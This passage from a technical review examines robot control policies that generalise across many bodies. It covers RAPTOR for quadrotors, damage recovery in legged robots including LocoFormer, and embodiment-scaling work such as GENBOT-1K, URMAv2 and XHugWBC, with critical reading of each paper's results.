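The average error on the nine craft was 0.11 m on the slow loop and 0.20 m on the fast one, with no obvious trend by weight. The description "within the training distribution" fits these craft only loosely. The paper gives no thrust-to-weight ratio for six of them, so it is partly an assumption that they fall inside the training range of 1.5 to 5. It also lists the ARPL craft as asymmetric and the M5StampFly as flexible, and training included neither property. The often-quoted upper weight of 2.4 kg is for the x500 with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached.

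Only the Crazyflie has a specialist for comparison, an earlier policy trained for that craft alone. On the same fast figure-eight, the specialist's error was 0.17 m and RAPTOR's was 0.19 m. Ignoring height, the errors were 0.15 m and 0.19 m. Using a general policy instead of a specialist therefore added 2 to 4 cm of error on this craft, but the paper does not measure this difference on the other nine.

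The errors grew at higher speeds. The Crazyflie Brushless reached 4.5 metres per second with an error of 0.50 m. When pushed beyond their limits, the Hummingbird and the Meteor75 Pro stayed stable but overshot so much that the figure-eight was barely recognisable. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the main cause is a lack of lookahead, since the policy receives the target's current position and velocity but not its future path. If they are right, a specialist without lookahead would have much the same problem, and the poor tracking at speed is little evidence that using one network for many craft worsens performance.

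PX4's *RAPTOR*, a documentation page for the PX4 autopilot software, reports faster flights outdoors in moderate wind, with good tracking of figure-eights at up to 12 metres per second and reliable straight-line flight above 17 metres per second. It also reports that there were no crashes, but it labels the module experimental. The drone in *VLN on the Fly* uses RAPTOR as its flight controller without retraining, so the network has also flown a drone chosen by another team.

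### What the memory holds

To find out what the 16 numbers encode, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a craft's thrust-to-weight ratio from them. On data held out from the fit, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of about 0.2. Training never required the network to output this ratio. The estimate quickly became roughly right and kept improving during the flight. This is implicit system identification, although the formula shows only that the memory contains the information, not that the policy uses it.

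Several of the real craft with simpler state estimators bobbed slowly up and down. On these craft, the network received velocity readings directly from a motion-capture system, probably with a delay. The team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and blending in accelerometer readings greatly reduced it. The team thinks the network estimates a craft's thrust by comparing its recent commands with the change in velocity, so a late reading makes the estimate wrong. The bobbing does not prove this, because delay can also destabilise a controller with no memory, as the toy model showed. In the team's experience, delays and other quirks of the flight software were a bigger obstacle on real craft than errors in the simulated physics.

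Memory also creates a problem that the teachers do not have. Because the network receives position and velocity relative to the target, a sudden jump in the target's speed produces the same readings as a craft with impossibly strong motors would. To prepare the student for moving targets, the team had it follow smoothly wandering ones in half of the training flights, but they acknowledge that sudden steps in the target remain poorly covered.

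To test how fast the policy's memory fills, a pilot flew a quadrotor by hand to 4.5 metres per second and then switched the policy on in mid-air. Starting with its memory at zero, the policy stopped the craft and brought it back to the point of activation. The paper's abstract says that adaptation happens "within milliseconds", which is hard to take literally because motors with response times of 30 milliseconds or more cannot show their full strength any sooner. Tens of milliseconds for a first rough estimate would fit the evidence better, and getting the craft to hover takes longer.

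The student trained on flights of at most 500 steps, or five seconds. In the figure-eight tests it flew for about 50 seconds, ten times the training maximum, and in other flights it flew for several minutes until the battery was empty. The team noticed no decline in performance. Longer flights need not reduce performance, because each new command and response provides fresh evidence about the quadrotor, and the policy does not need information from a minute earlier.

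### Tests outside the training range

All the training craft had four identical motors and propellers. In one test, Eschmann and colleagues replaced one, two and then three of a craft's two-blade propellers with assorted three-blade ones, so the same command produced different thrust at each corner. The policy kept the craft stable and followed trajectories with every combination. In another test, someone hit a hovering craft hard from below with a tool, tilting it by more than 90 degrees. The craft lost height but recovered. When they rested the tool on top of a flying craft, the craft returned to its target height. A memoryless controller like the one in the height example could not do this.

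Outdoors, the x500 flew in wind of about 7 metres per second, with gusts up to 10, and showed no sign of instability. The first description of the training method included no outside forces, but a revised one adds a random push to the simulation, so how unfamiliar the wind was depends on which version was used. The same craft hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles and followed trajectories with half that load. If the listed thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.2 applies to the empty craft, the full load reduced it to about 1.6, just inside the training range.

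These tests cover an unusual variety of changes, but they are demonstrations without success rates. The simulated Flightmare craft gives a clearer measurement. Its thrust-to-weight ratio is about 12, more than twice the training maximum, so it hovers at roughly 8 per cent of full thrust, while the most powerful training craft needed 20 per cent. The policy kept it stable, with errors of 0.32 and 0.35 m. These fall to 0.22 and 0.23 m when height is left out, which implies a height error of about a quarter of a metre, so the memory apparently corrected only part of the excess thrust. Tracking was excellent when the team capped an overpowered craft's ratio at 5, which suggests that the ratio itself was the cause.

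### Does flight control need separate layers?

*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied RMA's method to flight, using a code of eight numbers that a second network estimates from the last 0.2 seconds. Its policy sets the motor speeds, but, as in a conventional control chain, a separate higher-level controller sets the target thrust and rotation rate. RAPTOR's network does both jobs and is 55 times smaller.

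Zhang and colleagues flew two quadcopters whose masses differ by a factor of 3.7 and whose motor constants differ by a factor of more than 100. Eschmann and colleagues call these quadcopters "relatively similar" because their thrust-to-weight ratios are 3.2 and 3.6. The two groups judge similarity differently because their policies' outputs are in different units. Zhang's policy outputs motor speeds, so it has to account for the hundredfold difference in motor constants. RAPTOR outputs a fraction of full power, and two quadcopters with the same thrust-to-weight ratio hover at nearly the same fraction whatever motors they have.

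In calm conditions, the adaptive policy was less precise than a controller tuned to each craft, with position errors of 3.3 against 1.7 cm on the small craft and 5.7 against 4.6 cm on the large one. But it handled changes to the craft better. With an off-centre load on the large craft, its error was 17 cm, compared with 40 cm for the tuned controller. When one motor lost 20 per cent of its thrust, the tuned controller failed on the large craft, while the adaptive policy kept hovering. Each figure comes from only three flights.

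Zhang and colleagues also tried merging the two layers into one network. In simulation, on a range of craft 16 times wider than the training range, the merged version succeeded in 28 per cent of runs and the layered one in 95 per cent. They concluded that separate layers help a policy generalise. RAPTOR shows that a single network can do the work of both layers, so the merged version's poor results may have owed more to how it was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained it on all the craft together, and RAPTOR's team also failed to train one policy on all their craft by reinforcement learning. RAPTOR seems to have succeeded because its team first trained a specialist policy for each craft, but this is only an inference, since the two papers used different craft and ranges.

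*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises RAPTOR's training as computationally intensive and complex, and objects that the policy does not explicitly estimate outside forces. The first criticism seems overstated, since training takes a day and a half on a laptop. The second matters more to an operator who wants to know why a quadrotor is flying poorly and has no force estimate to inspect.

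A more basic restriction is that RAPTOR covers only flat, symmetric quadrotors in an X layout, as Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*. Their policy receives an embodiment descriptor, built around a matrix that gives the acceleration each motor produces in every direction, scaled by the craft's mass and inertia. They trained it in five minutes on one graphics card and flew it on three real six-rotor craft, including one with motors at random positions and angles. However, someone has to measure the craft first, and a broken propeller or a new load would make the description wrong.

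## A robot that loses the use of its legs while walking: LocoFormer

When a robot breaks a leg, the description of its body that it relies on becomes outdated, and usually nobody is there to measure it again. Roboticists have worked on recovery from damage for about twenty years, and reported recovery times have fallen from hours to seconds. The early systems stopped to experiment, but LocoFormer, a walking policy that the company Skild AI published in 2025, adjusts while the robot walks. If the robot falls, the policy keeps its memory of the fall for the next attempt.

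### Recovery by experiment

*Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot with eight motors that works out its own shape. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts. A search program then produces 15 self-models, which are simulated robots with different arrangements of limbs, that fit the recordings so far. The program finds the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, and the robot performs it because the result will be the most informative. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model and searches for a gait that works in it. When the lower part of one leg broke off, the program started again from the old model, found that a leg had become shorter and produced a new gait.

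The robot made few movements, but each run took around 250,000 simulations. According to Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, the researchers set the time between movements to 20 minutes, so 16 movements would take about five hours. Bongard expected more computers to shorten this time.

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), Koos, Cully and Mouret rebuilt the method on a six-legged robot. Each run took about 250 minutes, and none produced a working gait. Some of the self-models had the wrong shape, and some gaits that worked in simulation made the real robot fall over or walk backwards. Their own method doesn't diagnose the damage. It keeps the model of the undamaged robot and looks for gaits that perform as well on the real robot as in the model. These gaits tend not to rely on the broken part. The search took 25 three-second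 tests and about 20 minutes in total.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues did most of the search for gaits before the robot was damaged. Over two weeks, a computer simulated 40 million gaits for an intact six-legged robot and kept the fastest of each type. The share of time that each leg spends on the ground defines a gait's type. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

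When damage slows the robot down, it tries the gait with the highest prediction and measures its actual speed. It then corrects the predictions for similar gaits. Leaving out sensor noise, the new prediction for a gait x after one test of a gait y is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, y)·(measured speed of y − P(y))

where P is the speed on the map and k is a similarity score, which is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map gives 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.08, while the prediction for a very different gait hardly changes. One bad test can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that depend on the broken leg. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

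Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of six conditions. In the four conditions with damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. With one leg missing, the robot reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard gait on the same damaged robot. It reached 0.17 with two legs missing and 0.32 when intact. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Recovers Instinctively*, Bongard called the work "very exciting" but doubted it would scale to more complex machines, because the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with complexity.

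A short trial can also be misleading. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated a damaged six-legged robot without returning it to its starting position between trials. Kim's method uses long simulated runs to predict whether a gait will keep working. Over 108 tasks, its final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, than the final gait of a search modelled on Cully's, and 0.086 higher than the robot's default gait with no adaptation.

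Together, the two figures imply that the search modelled on Cully's ended with slightly worse results than leaving the gait alone. But it chose from only 24 gaits, so this is weak evidence against searching a map of 13,000 gaits. When Kim also counted how well the robot moved during the search, the new method had no clear advantage over leaving the gait alone, presumably because poor trials cancelled out much of the later gain. Scores after amputation and fracture stayed low in absolute terms.

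A six-legged robot can get through some bad trials without falling because it usually has several feet on the ground. Even so, when Koos and colleagues removed a hind leg, the robot tipped over in about half of their 25 tests. A robot walking on two or four legs may fall within a second of the damage, so it has to change how it moves before it can complete even one such test.

### A hundred thousand bodies and no description

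In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 simulated robots. A program generated two-legged and four-legged robots, with and without wheels. It varied the joints, their order along the leg, mass, centre of mass, inertia, control gains and joint limits. The team did not give the program the exact measurements of any commercial robot.

The policy receives no embodiment descriptor. Liu and colleagues object that descriptors take a lot of work to measure and become inaccurate as the robot wears. *PolyMorph* (2026), a later paper on legged robots, distinguishes LocoFormer's approach from building the body's shape into the network.

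The generated robots have different numbers of joints, so the team made one list of joints long enough to cover most current legged robots. The network outputs a target position for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the entries for the joints it has. A new robot is therefore not completely unknown, since someone has to match its motors to the list. According to the team's *LocoFormer* project page (2025), setting up a new robot takes minutes.

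Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist for one robot. Spread over 100,000 robots, that is 0.005 days per robot, compared with one day for a specialist. This comparison slightly overstates LocoFormer's efficiency, because nobody needs a controller for most of the generated robots.

### A memory that survives a fall

A fall normally ends a training episode, and the next one starts with an empty memory. In LocoFormer's training, an episode consists of several trials on the same body. After a fall the simulator stands the robot up again, but the policy's memory stays. Training maximises the expected reward over the whole episode:

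J(π) = E[Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁)·rᵢ(t)]

Here i counts the trials, t counts the steps within a trial, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps in all the earlier trials. Rewards from later trials count towards the same total, so the policy scores higher if it can use what an early fall revealed about the body. In practice, Liu and colleagues drew a random time allowance for each episode, let the robot fall and restart as often as it needed within that time, and then ran a final trial. They started with short trials and allowances and lengthened them later.

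On the real robot, the network's parameters stay fixed while the history it receives as input changes. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) compares this to in-context learning in language models, with the record of a failed attempt serving as a prompt for the next one.

LocoFormer's network is a transformer, which chooses each action by comparing the current step with stored records of earlier ones. With a plain transformer, the computing cost grows with the square of the history's length. The team therefore used a variant called Transformer-XL, which divides the history into segments of 128 steps. Each layer of the network can read the current segment and the one before it. The records of that earlier segment already contain information from the segment before that, so each extra layer reaches one segment further back. With six layers the longest possible reach is

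(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

At 50 steps a second, the memory's longest possible reach is about 18 seconds. On a real robot, the network stores only the latest 2 × 128 − 1 = 255 steps, or 5.1 seconds. Older events can affect an action only indirectly, through their influence on the records still stored. RMA uses half a second of history, so LocoFormer's direct memory is about 10 times as long and its longest possible reach about 36 times as long.

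A fall is therefore no longer in the policy's memory after at most 18 seconds of further walking. This may not matter much, because by then the policy can use several seconds of successful walking on the same body.

### Ten commercial robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten existing robots that were not in the training set. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and strong domain randomisation. The score is the distance travelled towards a randomly placed goal, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

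| Robot | LocoFormer, zero-shot | LocoFormer after 5 s of practice | GRU | Short memory plus kinematics | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (two legs) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| H1 (two legs) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GR1 (two legs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid (two legs) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
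| A1 (four legs) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Spot (four legs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AnyMal C (four legs) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRON1-W (wheels) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Go2-W (wheels) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The spread of TRON1's scores suggests that its average fell below 1 because a few runs failed completely, not because every run stopped slightly short. If every score were either 0 or 1, an average of 0.87 would give a standard deviation of 0.34, and TRON1's was 0.31. If the low averages do come from complete failures, TRON1 failed in about one run in eight without practice and about one in 25 after five seconds of practice. This improvement is the best evidence that LocoFormer benefits from earlier attempts, because the policy and the robot are the same in both columns.

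The GRU policy was trained the same way as LocoFormer but used a recurrent memory, like RAPTOR's. It averaged 0.37, but recurrent memory can still work for unfamiliar bodies, as it does in RAPTOR. RAPTOR's student learned from specialist teachers and the GRU policy had none, so the GRU policy's low score may come from the training method as much as from the network.

The comparison with the short-memory policy is harder to interpret because the policies differed in both memory and input. The short-memory policy could use only 64 steps of history, or 1.3 seconds, but it received each robot's kinematics, the geometry of its limbs and joints. LocoFormer had far more memory but no kinematics. The result suggests that long experience can more than make up for missing kinematics, but it doesn't show how much each one helps separately. To measure that, the team would have needed to test a short-memory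 policy without kinematics or a long-memory policy with them.

The gap also varies a lot between robots, and long memory seems to matter most on those that are hard to balance. On the three four-legged robots, the short-memory policy averaged 0.94 and LocoFormer 0.96. On the five two-legged robots, the averages were 0.68 and 0.95. TRON1 accounts for much of the gap, and the averages over the other nine robots are 0.86 and 0.97.

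It is only partly clear how unfamiliar the ten robots were. The Berkeley Humanoid has two angled hip joints, while the generated two-legged robots have at most one, and the G1 has offset joint axes that the generator cannot produce. LocoFormer still scored 0.98 and 0.96 on them. For the other eight, Liu and colleagues don't give the exact training ranges or the distance to the most similar generated robot, so some of these eight may differ little from robots the generator could produce.

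In a separate test clearly beyond the training range, the team doubled the ranges of domain randomisation and ran newly generated robots on rough ground, with 50,000 runs for each length of practice. Robots of all four kinds stayed up longer the more they practised, and the improvement continued over several seconds. Each run lasted at most six seconds, so the test measured early falls, not how well the robots walked.

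To see whether the network's internal activity differed between bodies, Liu and colleagues recorded the average output of its second layer while it controlled four types of humanoid. The outputs were similar for the first second but had formed separate clusters by five seconds. The network had evidently come to respond differently to the bodies, though some of the separation may reflect differences in how the robots moved.

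### Damage to real robots

The team ran the policy, without retraining it, on four physical robots made by Unitree: the humanoids G1 and H1, the four-legged Go2, and its wheeled version, the Go2-W. They then changed the robots' bodies in several ways.

In one test, the researchers locked one knee of a walking Go2 by overriding the knee's commands with a fixed value. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. The training set contained no three-legged robots, but its joint limits varied widely, so a knee with little movement may not have been entirely new. The wheeled robot also kept its balance with one or two legs locked.

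According to the project page, each robot's shape and physical properties stayed fixed throughout a training episode. A knee that locks mid-walk is therefore also a kind of event that did not occur in training, because the memory still holds several seconds of data from a healthy leg. RMA's training, by contrast, changed the load and floor during an episode. The team says that keeping each body fixed is one reason LocoFormer may adapt too slowly to a sudden disturbance on some difficult bodies. In such cases the robot falls and can use the memory of the fall in a new attempt.

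In another test, the researchers disabled the Go2-W's wheels while it was rolling. The policy switched to a walking gait, and when the wheels worked again it went back to rolling, which takes less energy. The switch back suggests that the policy was responding to the state of the wheels, because a policy that had only become more cautious after the disturbance would have kept walking. Liu and colleagues say they locked the wheels by setting the control gains to zero, although this would normally leave a motor free to turn. In either case, the wheels no longer responded to commands, and the policy could detect that from its recent history.

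The researchers also attached stilts to a robot, making its legs longer relative to its body than any in training. It took a few unsteady steps, then adjusted the timing and placement of its feet and walked steadily. When they added weight to a robot, it changed its gait and kept its balance. They do not report how much weight they added.

The most drastic change was removing the lower legs, which took away four working joints and left the robot to walk on its knees. At first it only stepped in place. In the paper's main text, Liu and colleagues report that it found a gait with large thigh swings after 7 to 8 seconds. Skild AI gives the same time, but a figure caption in the paper gives "tens of seconds".

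The difference affects which explanations of the recovery are possible. Even 8 seconds is longer than the 5.1 seconds that the network stores directly, and tens of seconds would exceed its maximum reach of 18 seconds. If the caption is right, the policy cannot have built up evidence steadily from the first step to the last. It may instead have varied its movements until a large swing happened to work, then kept using it.

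Skild AI reports that a controller trained for a single robot flipped over after the same amputation. This is a weak baseline, because that controller had not been trained on other bodies. A single-robot controller trained with many kinds of leg damage, or a trial-and-error search like Cully's, would have been a stronger baseline.

To test memory across falls, the researchers used a four-legged robot balancing on its hind legs. The robot had no ankle motors and touched the ground at only one point per leg, so it could fall before the policy had adapted to its body. It fell on the first attempt. The researchers kept the record of each failed attempt in the policy's memory, and on the third attempt the robot walked steadily and withstood pushes and added weight.

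One sequence of three attempts is weak evidence of learning. A robot with no memory and a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would walk by the third attempt 70 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with the memory cleared between attempts would distinguish learning from luck, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing this on hardware. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised the score of the TRON1, which also lacks ankles, across 1,000 environments, and this makes learning a more plausible explanation.

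### Trial counts and outside tests

Neither the paper nor Skild AI's account gives the number of physical trials or the failure rate. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 per cent, so the demonstrations show that these recoveries are possible, but not how often to expect them. Cully's hexapod recovered far more slowly, but Cully and colleagues reported the speeds and recovery times over 40 runs per condition.

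Skild AI's later work has focused on other problems. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, describes its S1 model, which learns a task from a single video. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a policy that practised football for 140 simulated years and then played on a real humanoid. The post includes no tests on damaged or unfamiliar robots. Outside programmers have published code for LocoFormer's architecture on PyPI, a library of Python software, but no independent group appears to have repeated the damage tests.

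The closest outside evidence comes from *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, whose system kept a real Go2 walking with one leg fully locked, while policies without adaptation failed in that condition. The system took 0.4 seconds to produce an estimate, which is not directly comparable with the 2 to 3 seconds LocoFormer took to walk again with a locked knee.

The two systems were also trained differently. The outside system trained on a single basic body with restricted joint ranges and varied trunk mass, and its tests changed only those two properties. In that setting, its estimates improved with up to about one second of history, while longer histories helped little or made them worse. Half a second is apparently enough when the designers know which quantities may change. But the module has no output for a missing lower leg or a pair of stilts, which are the kinds of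 changes LocoFormer's longer memory is meant to handle.

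## Training on a thousand bodies to control an unseen one: GENBOT-1K

LocoFormer receives no description of its body and sometimes needs several seconds of walking to adapt to it. A file listing the links, joints and motors of a new, undamaged robot is often available, and a policy could use it from the first step. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained policies that use such descriptions and varied the number of bodies in training. They hypothesised that a policy trained on more bodies performs better on bodies it has never controlled, and they call this an embodiment scaling law.

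### A thousand robots from three templates

GENBOT-1K contains 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods (six-legged robots). A program builds each robot from a template for its class, choosing each property from a short list.

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Knee joints per leg | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Size of all parts, relative to the template | 0.8, 1, 1.2 |
| Thigh length and calf length, each | 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.6 |
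| Foot size | 1, 2 |
| Torso size (humanoids only) | 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.6 |
| Range of movement of the knees | 0.2, 0.6, 1 |

A leg without a knee has no calf either, so the foot attaches directly to the thigh. The team held out a random fifth of each class for testing, a total of 204 robots. The number of training robots is 817 in the main text but 808 in an appendix, and the stated amount of training data matches 808.

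The team first used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each training robot. This took about five days on 160 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours on a laptop for RAPTOR's thousand teachers. Each expert then walked for 12 seconds in 4,096 parallel simulations, which produced almost 2 billion recorded steps across all the experts. The team used these recordings to distil the experts into one student with 2.1 million parameters.

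Unlike RAPTOR's student, this student never controls a robot during its training, so compounding error is a greater risk. It also has no memory apart from its previous command, so nearly all its information about the body comes from the embodiment descriptor.

### One network for any number of joints

The student uses the Unified Robot Morphology Architecture (URMA), which Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues introduced in *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024). URMA applies the same small networks to every joint, so unlike an ordinary network, it doesn't need a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

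Each joint j has a description d, which stays fixed, and readings o, which change at every step. In the GENBOT-1K version, the description consists of 18 numbers, including the joint's position and rotation axis, its limits on angle, speed and torque, and the mass and size of the whole robot. The readings are the joint's angle, its speed and its previous command. The network then computes the robot's next movement in five steps:

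1. A network f encodes the joint's readings as a list of numbers.
2. A second network g encodes the joint's description as a list of the same length. A softmax function converts this list into positive weights that add up to one.
3. URMA multiplies each number in the first list by the matching weight and adds up the results for all joints, which gives a single list z.
4. A core network combines z with information about the whole robot, such as its tilt and the commanded speed.
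5. A decoder runs once for each joint. It combines the core network's output with that joint's description and weighted readings, and outputs a target angle.

The pooling in steps 2 and 3 is

z = Σⱼ w(dⱼ) ⊙ f(oⱼ), with w(dⱼ) = softmax(g(dⱼ)/τ)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The learned number τ controls how concentrated the weights are, and a small τ puts nearly all of a joint's weight on one entry.

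The entries of z act as slots. Each joint's description determines its weights over the slots, which sum to one. Suppose there are two slots, a knee has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a hip has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If f encodes the knee's readings as (1, 1) and the hip's as (−0.5, −0.5), then the weighted sum z is (0.8, −0.3). The first slot mostly reflects the knee and the second mostly the hip. Adding a third joint would change these values but not the number of entries, so the core network can stay the same. An unfamiliar joint whose description is close to a familiar one's will generally get similar weights, so the policy may handle it correctly.

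Bohlinger and colleagues trained the original URMA on 16 robots with reinforcement learning. When they held out the Unitree A1, a quadruped similar to several in the training set, the policy controlled it in simulation about as well as a specialist policy trained for a long time. The policy needed further training to walk well on the Silver Badger, which has an extra spine joint. On hardware, it also walked on the Honey Badger, a quadruped absent from training, though with a poorer gait than on the two robots tested from the training set.

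### How reward rises with the number of bodies

Ai, Dai and colleagues trained students on random subsets containing between 5 and 100 per cent of the training robots, then tested them all on the same held-out robots. Within a single class, training on the full set gave up to twice the reward of training on the smallest subset. The reward levelled off at around 100 training bodies for quadrupeds and hexapods, but was still rising at 278 for humanoids, probably because they are harder to balance. When the team combined the three classes, the average reward on the mixed test set rose from 18 with about 40 training bodies to nearly 30 with all of them.

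Every expert contributed the same number of steps, so adding bodies also added data. To separate the two effects, the team kept only 5 per cent of the bodies and gave the student more recordings of each. Quadrupling the smallest amount of data raised the reward almost to its peak, and further data added very little. This is good evidence that the extra bodies themselves helped.

The evidence that different classes help one another is weaker. On the mixed test set, the policy trained on all three classes earned two to five times the reward of policies trained on one. But about two-thirds of that test set belongs to classes that a single-class policy has never controlled, so a large gap was expected and doesn't show whether training on hexapods improves control of humanoids. In a map of the network's internal activity, the classes form separate clusters, and the team describes the learned features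 as generalising mostly within a class.

A reward of 30 is also hard to interpret. The reward scale differs between classes, and the curves don't show how often the robots fell or what a specialist would have scored on the held-out bodies.

### How far the word "law" applies

In research on language models, a scaling law is usually a formula for predicting how performance improves with more data or a larger model. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes an earlier robotics study that found a power law of this kind for the number of training environments and objects. Ai, Dai and colleagues don't fit a formula, so their curves can't be used to predict the reward for 2,000 bodies. They call their results "preliminary empirical evidence", which describes them better than "law" does. For robot arms, *OmniAct* (2026) also reports better performance on unseen bodies with more training bodies.

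The held-out robots come from the same generator as the training robots, and each property has at most five possible values. Every value therefore almost certainly appears in many training robots, and only the combination of values is new. This is the intermediate case that Kirk and colleagues describe.

Adding training robots at random fills gaps in this grid without extending it, which may be why the curves for quadrupeds and hexapods levelled off so early. The curves don't measure performance on robots with thighs twice the template's length.

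Other properties hardly vary. All the walking takes place on flat ground, and the generator fixes mass distribution, joint damping and motor type within each class. Results from 204 test bodies support the upward trend well for robots from this generator, but extending it to other robots requires separate evidence.

### The real Go2 and H1

The policy trained on the full set also ran on two real robots without further training, using only their description files. The Unitree Go2 walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel at commanded speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second. The H1 humanoid walked forwards, backwards and sideways on a flat laboratory floor at up to 0.5 metres per second. It walked less well than the Go2, and its sideways steps were slower than in simulation. The team suggests that training may need more varied humanoids. As with LocoFormer's hardware tests, the paper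 gives no success rates or trial counts.

Neither the Go2 nor the H1 was in the training set, but both partly inspired the templates. The team excluded the unmodified templates from training, so every training robot differs from the Go2 and the H1 in at least one property. The humanoid most like the H1 has joints only a few centimetres from the H1's positions and differs in height by about 10 cm. The real robots were therefore close to the centre of the training range.

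In one test, the team used software to restrict the Go2's right rear knee. According to the main text, the knee kept only 20 per cent of its normal range, but a figure caption describes the range as restricted "by 20%", which would leave 80 per cent. The main text is probably correct, since the appendix repeats its figure and the generator also uses a factor of 0.2. The robot held the restricted leg further back and walked with a steady limp. Training had included robots with stiff knees, though the generator may never have produced one with only one stiff knee.

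### Ten million variations of 49 robots

Training on far more bodies did not guarantee transfer to the H1. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained URMAv2, an improved version of the architecture, on 50 existing robot designs. They varied the size and mass of the robots' parts, the direction of their joint axes, the strength of their motors and many other properties. A new variation appeared about every ten seconds of simulated time, giving up to 10 million in one training run. Unlike a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation, URMAv2 receives these changes in the descriptor.

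URMAv2 also has a simpler decoder, which multiplies the core network's output by the joint's slot weights and adds up the results. The same weights therefore determine where a joint's readings go and which command it receives. Bohlinger and Peters trained the policy on all the robots together by reinforcement learning, without specialist teachers, in about 40 hours on one graphics card. RAPTOR's team could not get this kind of training to work for quadrotors, so whether specialist teachers are needed seems to depend on the robots and the training method. URMAv2 may have succeeded partly because its curriculum starts with small variations and widens them as the policy improves.

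To test transfer, Bohlinger and Peters trained on 49 robots and ran the policy on the one left out. The policy controlled a real Go2 and a real Silver Badger very well, even when people pushed the robots or pulled their legs. The Booster T1, a small humanoid, walked forwards and sideways reliably but often fell when it turned or walked backwards. The policy was too unstable to transfer to the H1, but the H1 walked well in every direction once it was one of the training robots.

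Training on millions of variations on other robots thus failed to prepare a policy for the H1, while training on 278 humanoids built around a rough copy of it was enough for basic walking. The most plausible explanation is that GENBOT-1K's training bodies were much closer to the H1, but the two projects also used different training methods and simulators, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### Bodies that could exist

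Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* that training bodies must also be physically possible. A solid object's resistance to rotation about one axis cannot exceed the sum of its resistances about the other two. Randomly changing these resistances can break this rule and produce a body that no one could build.

Their method, XHugWBC, combines the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of each body part in a 4 × 4 matrix J. The part is physically possible if J is symmetric and positive definite, which means that J can be written as L·Lᵀ for some invertible matrix L. XHugWBC replaces J with

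J′ = (UL)(UL)ᵀ

where U is a random invertible matrix of a suitable form. This product is always positive definite, so the new part is always possible. Physically, U stretches, skews or shifts the part and changes its density. The method also locks joints at random, so the training robots have between 12 and 32 working joints.

In simulation, the policy kept 12 humanoids upright in every run and achieved about 85 per cent of the reward of specialist policies trained on each robot. Its average error in forward speed was 0.084 metres per second, compared with 0.060 for the specialists. Further training on each robot raised the policy's reward to about 10 per cent above that of the specialists.

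Xue and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on bodies whose parts they approximated as boxes, a simplification they attribute to GENBOT-1K among others. That policy worked on only a few humanoids, which had similar masses and joint layouts. Xue and colleagues tested their own version of a competing method, but the result suggests that GENBOT-1K's fixed mass distribution is a limitation.

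On hardware, the XHugWBC policy walked on seven humanoids without failure. In five trials on each robot at a commanded 0.6 metres per second, the average speed error ranged from 0.062 to 0.131 metres per second, which was 27 to 108 per cent higher than in simulation. Two of the seven robots were only loosely "unseen", because they are versions of the Unitree G1, the template for all the training bodies. These two had the lowest errors, though the Booster T1 came close at 0.069 metres per second.

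### Choosing the training robots

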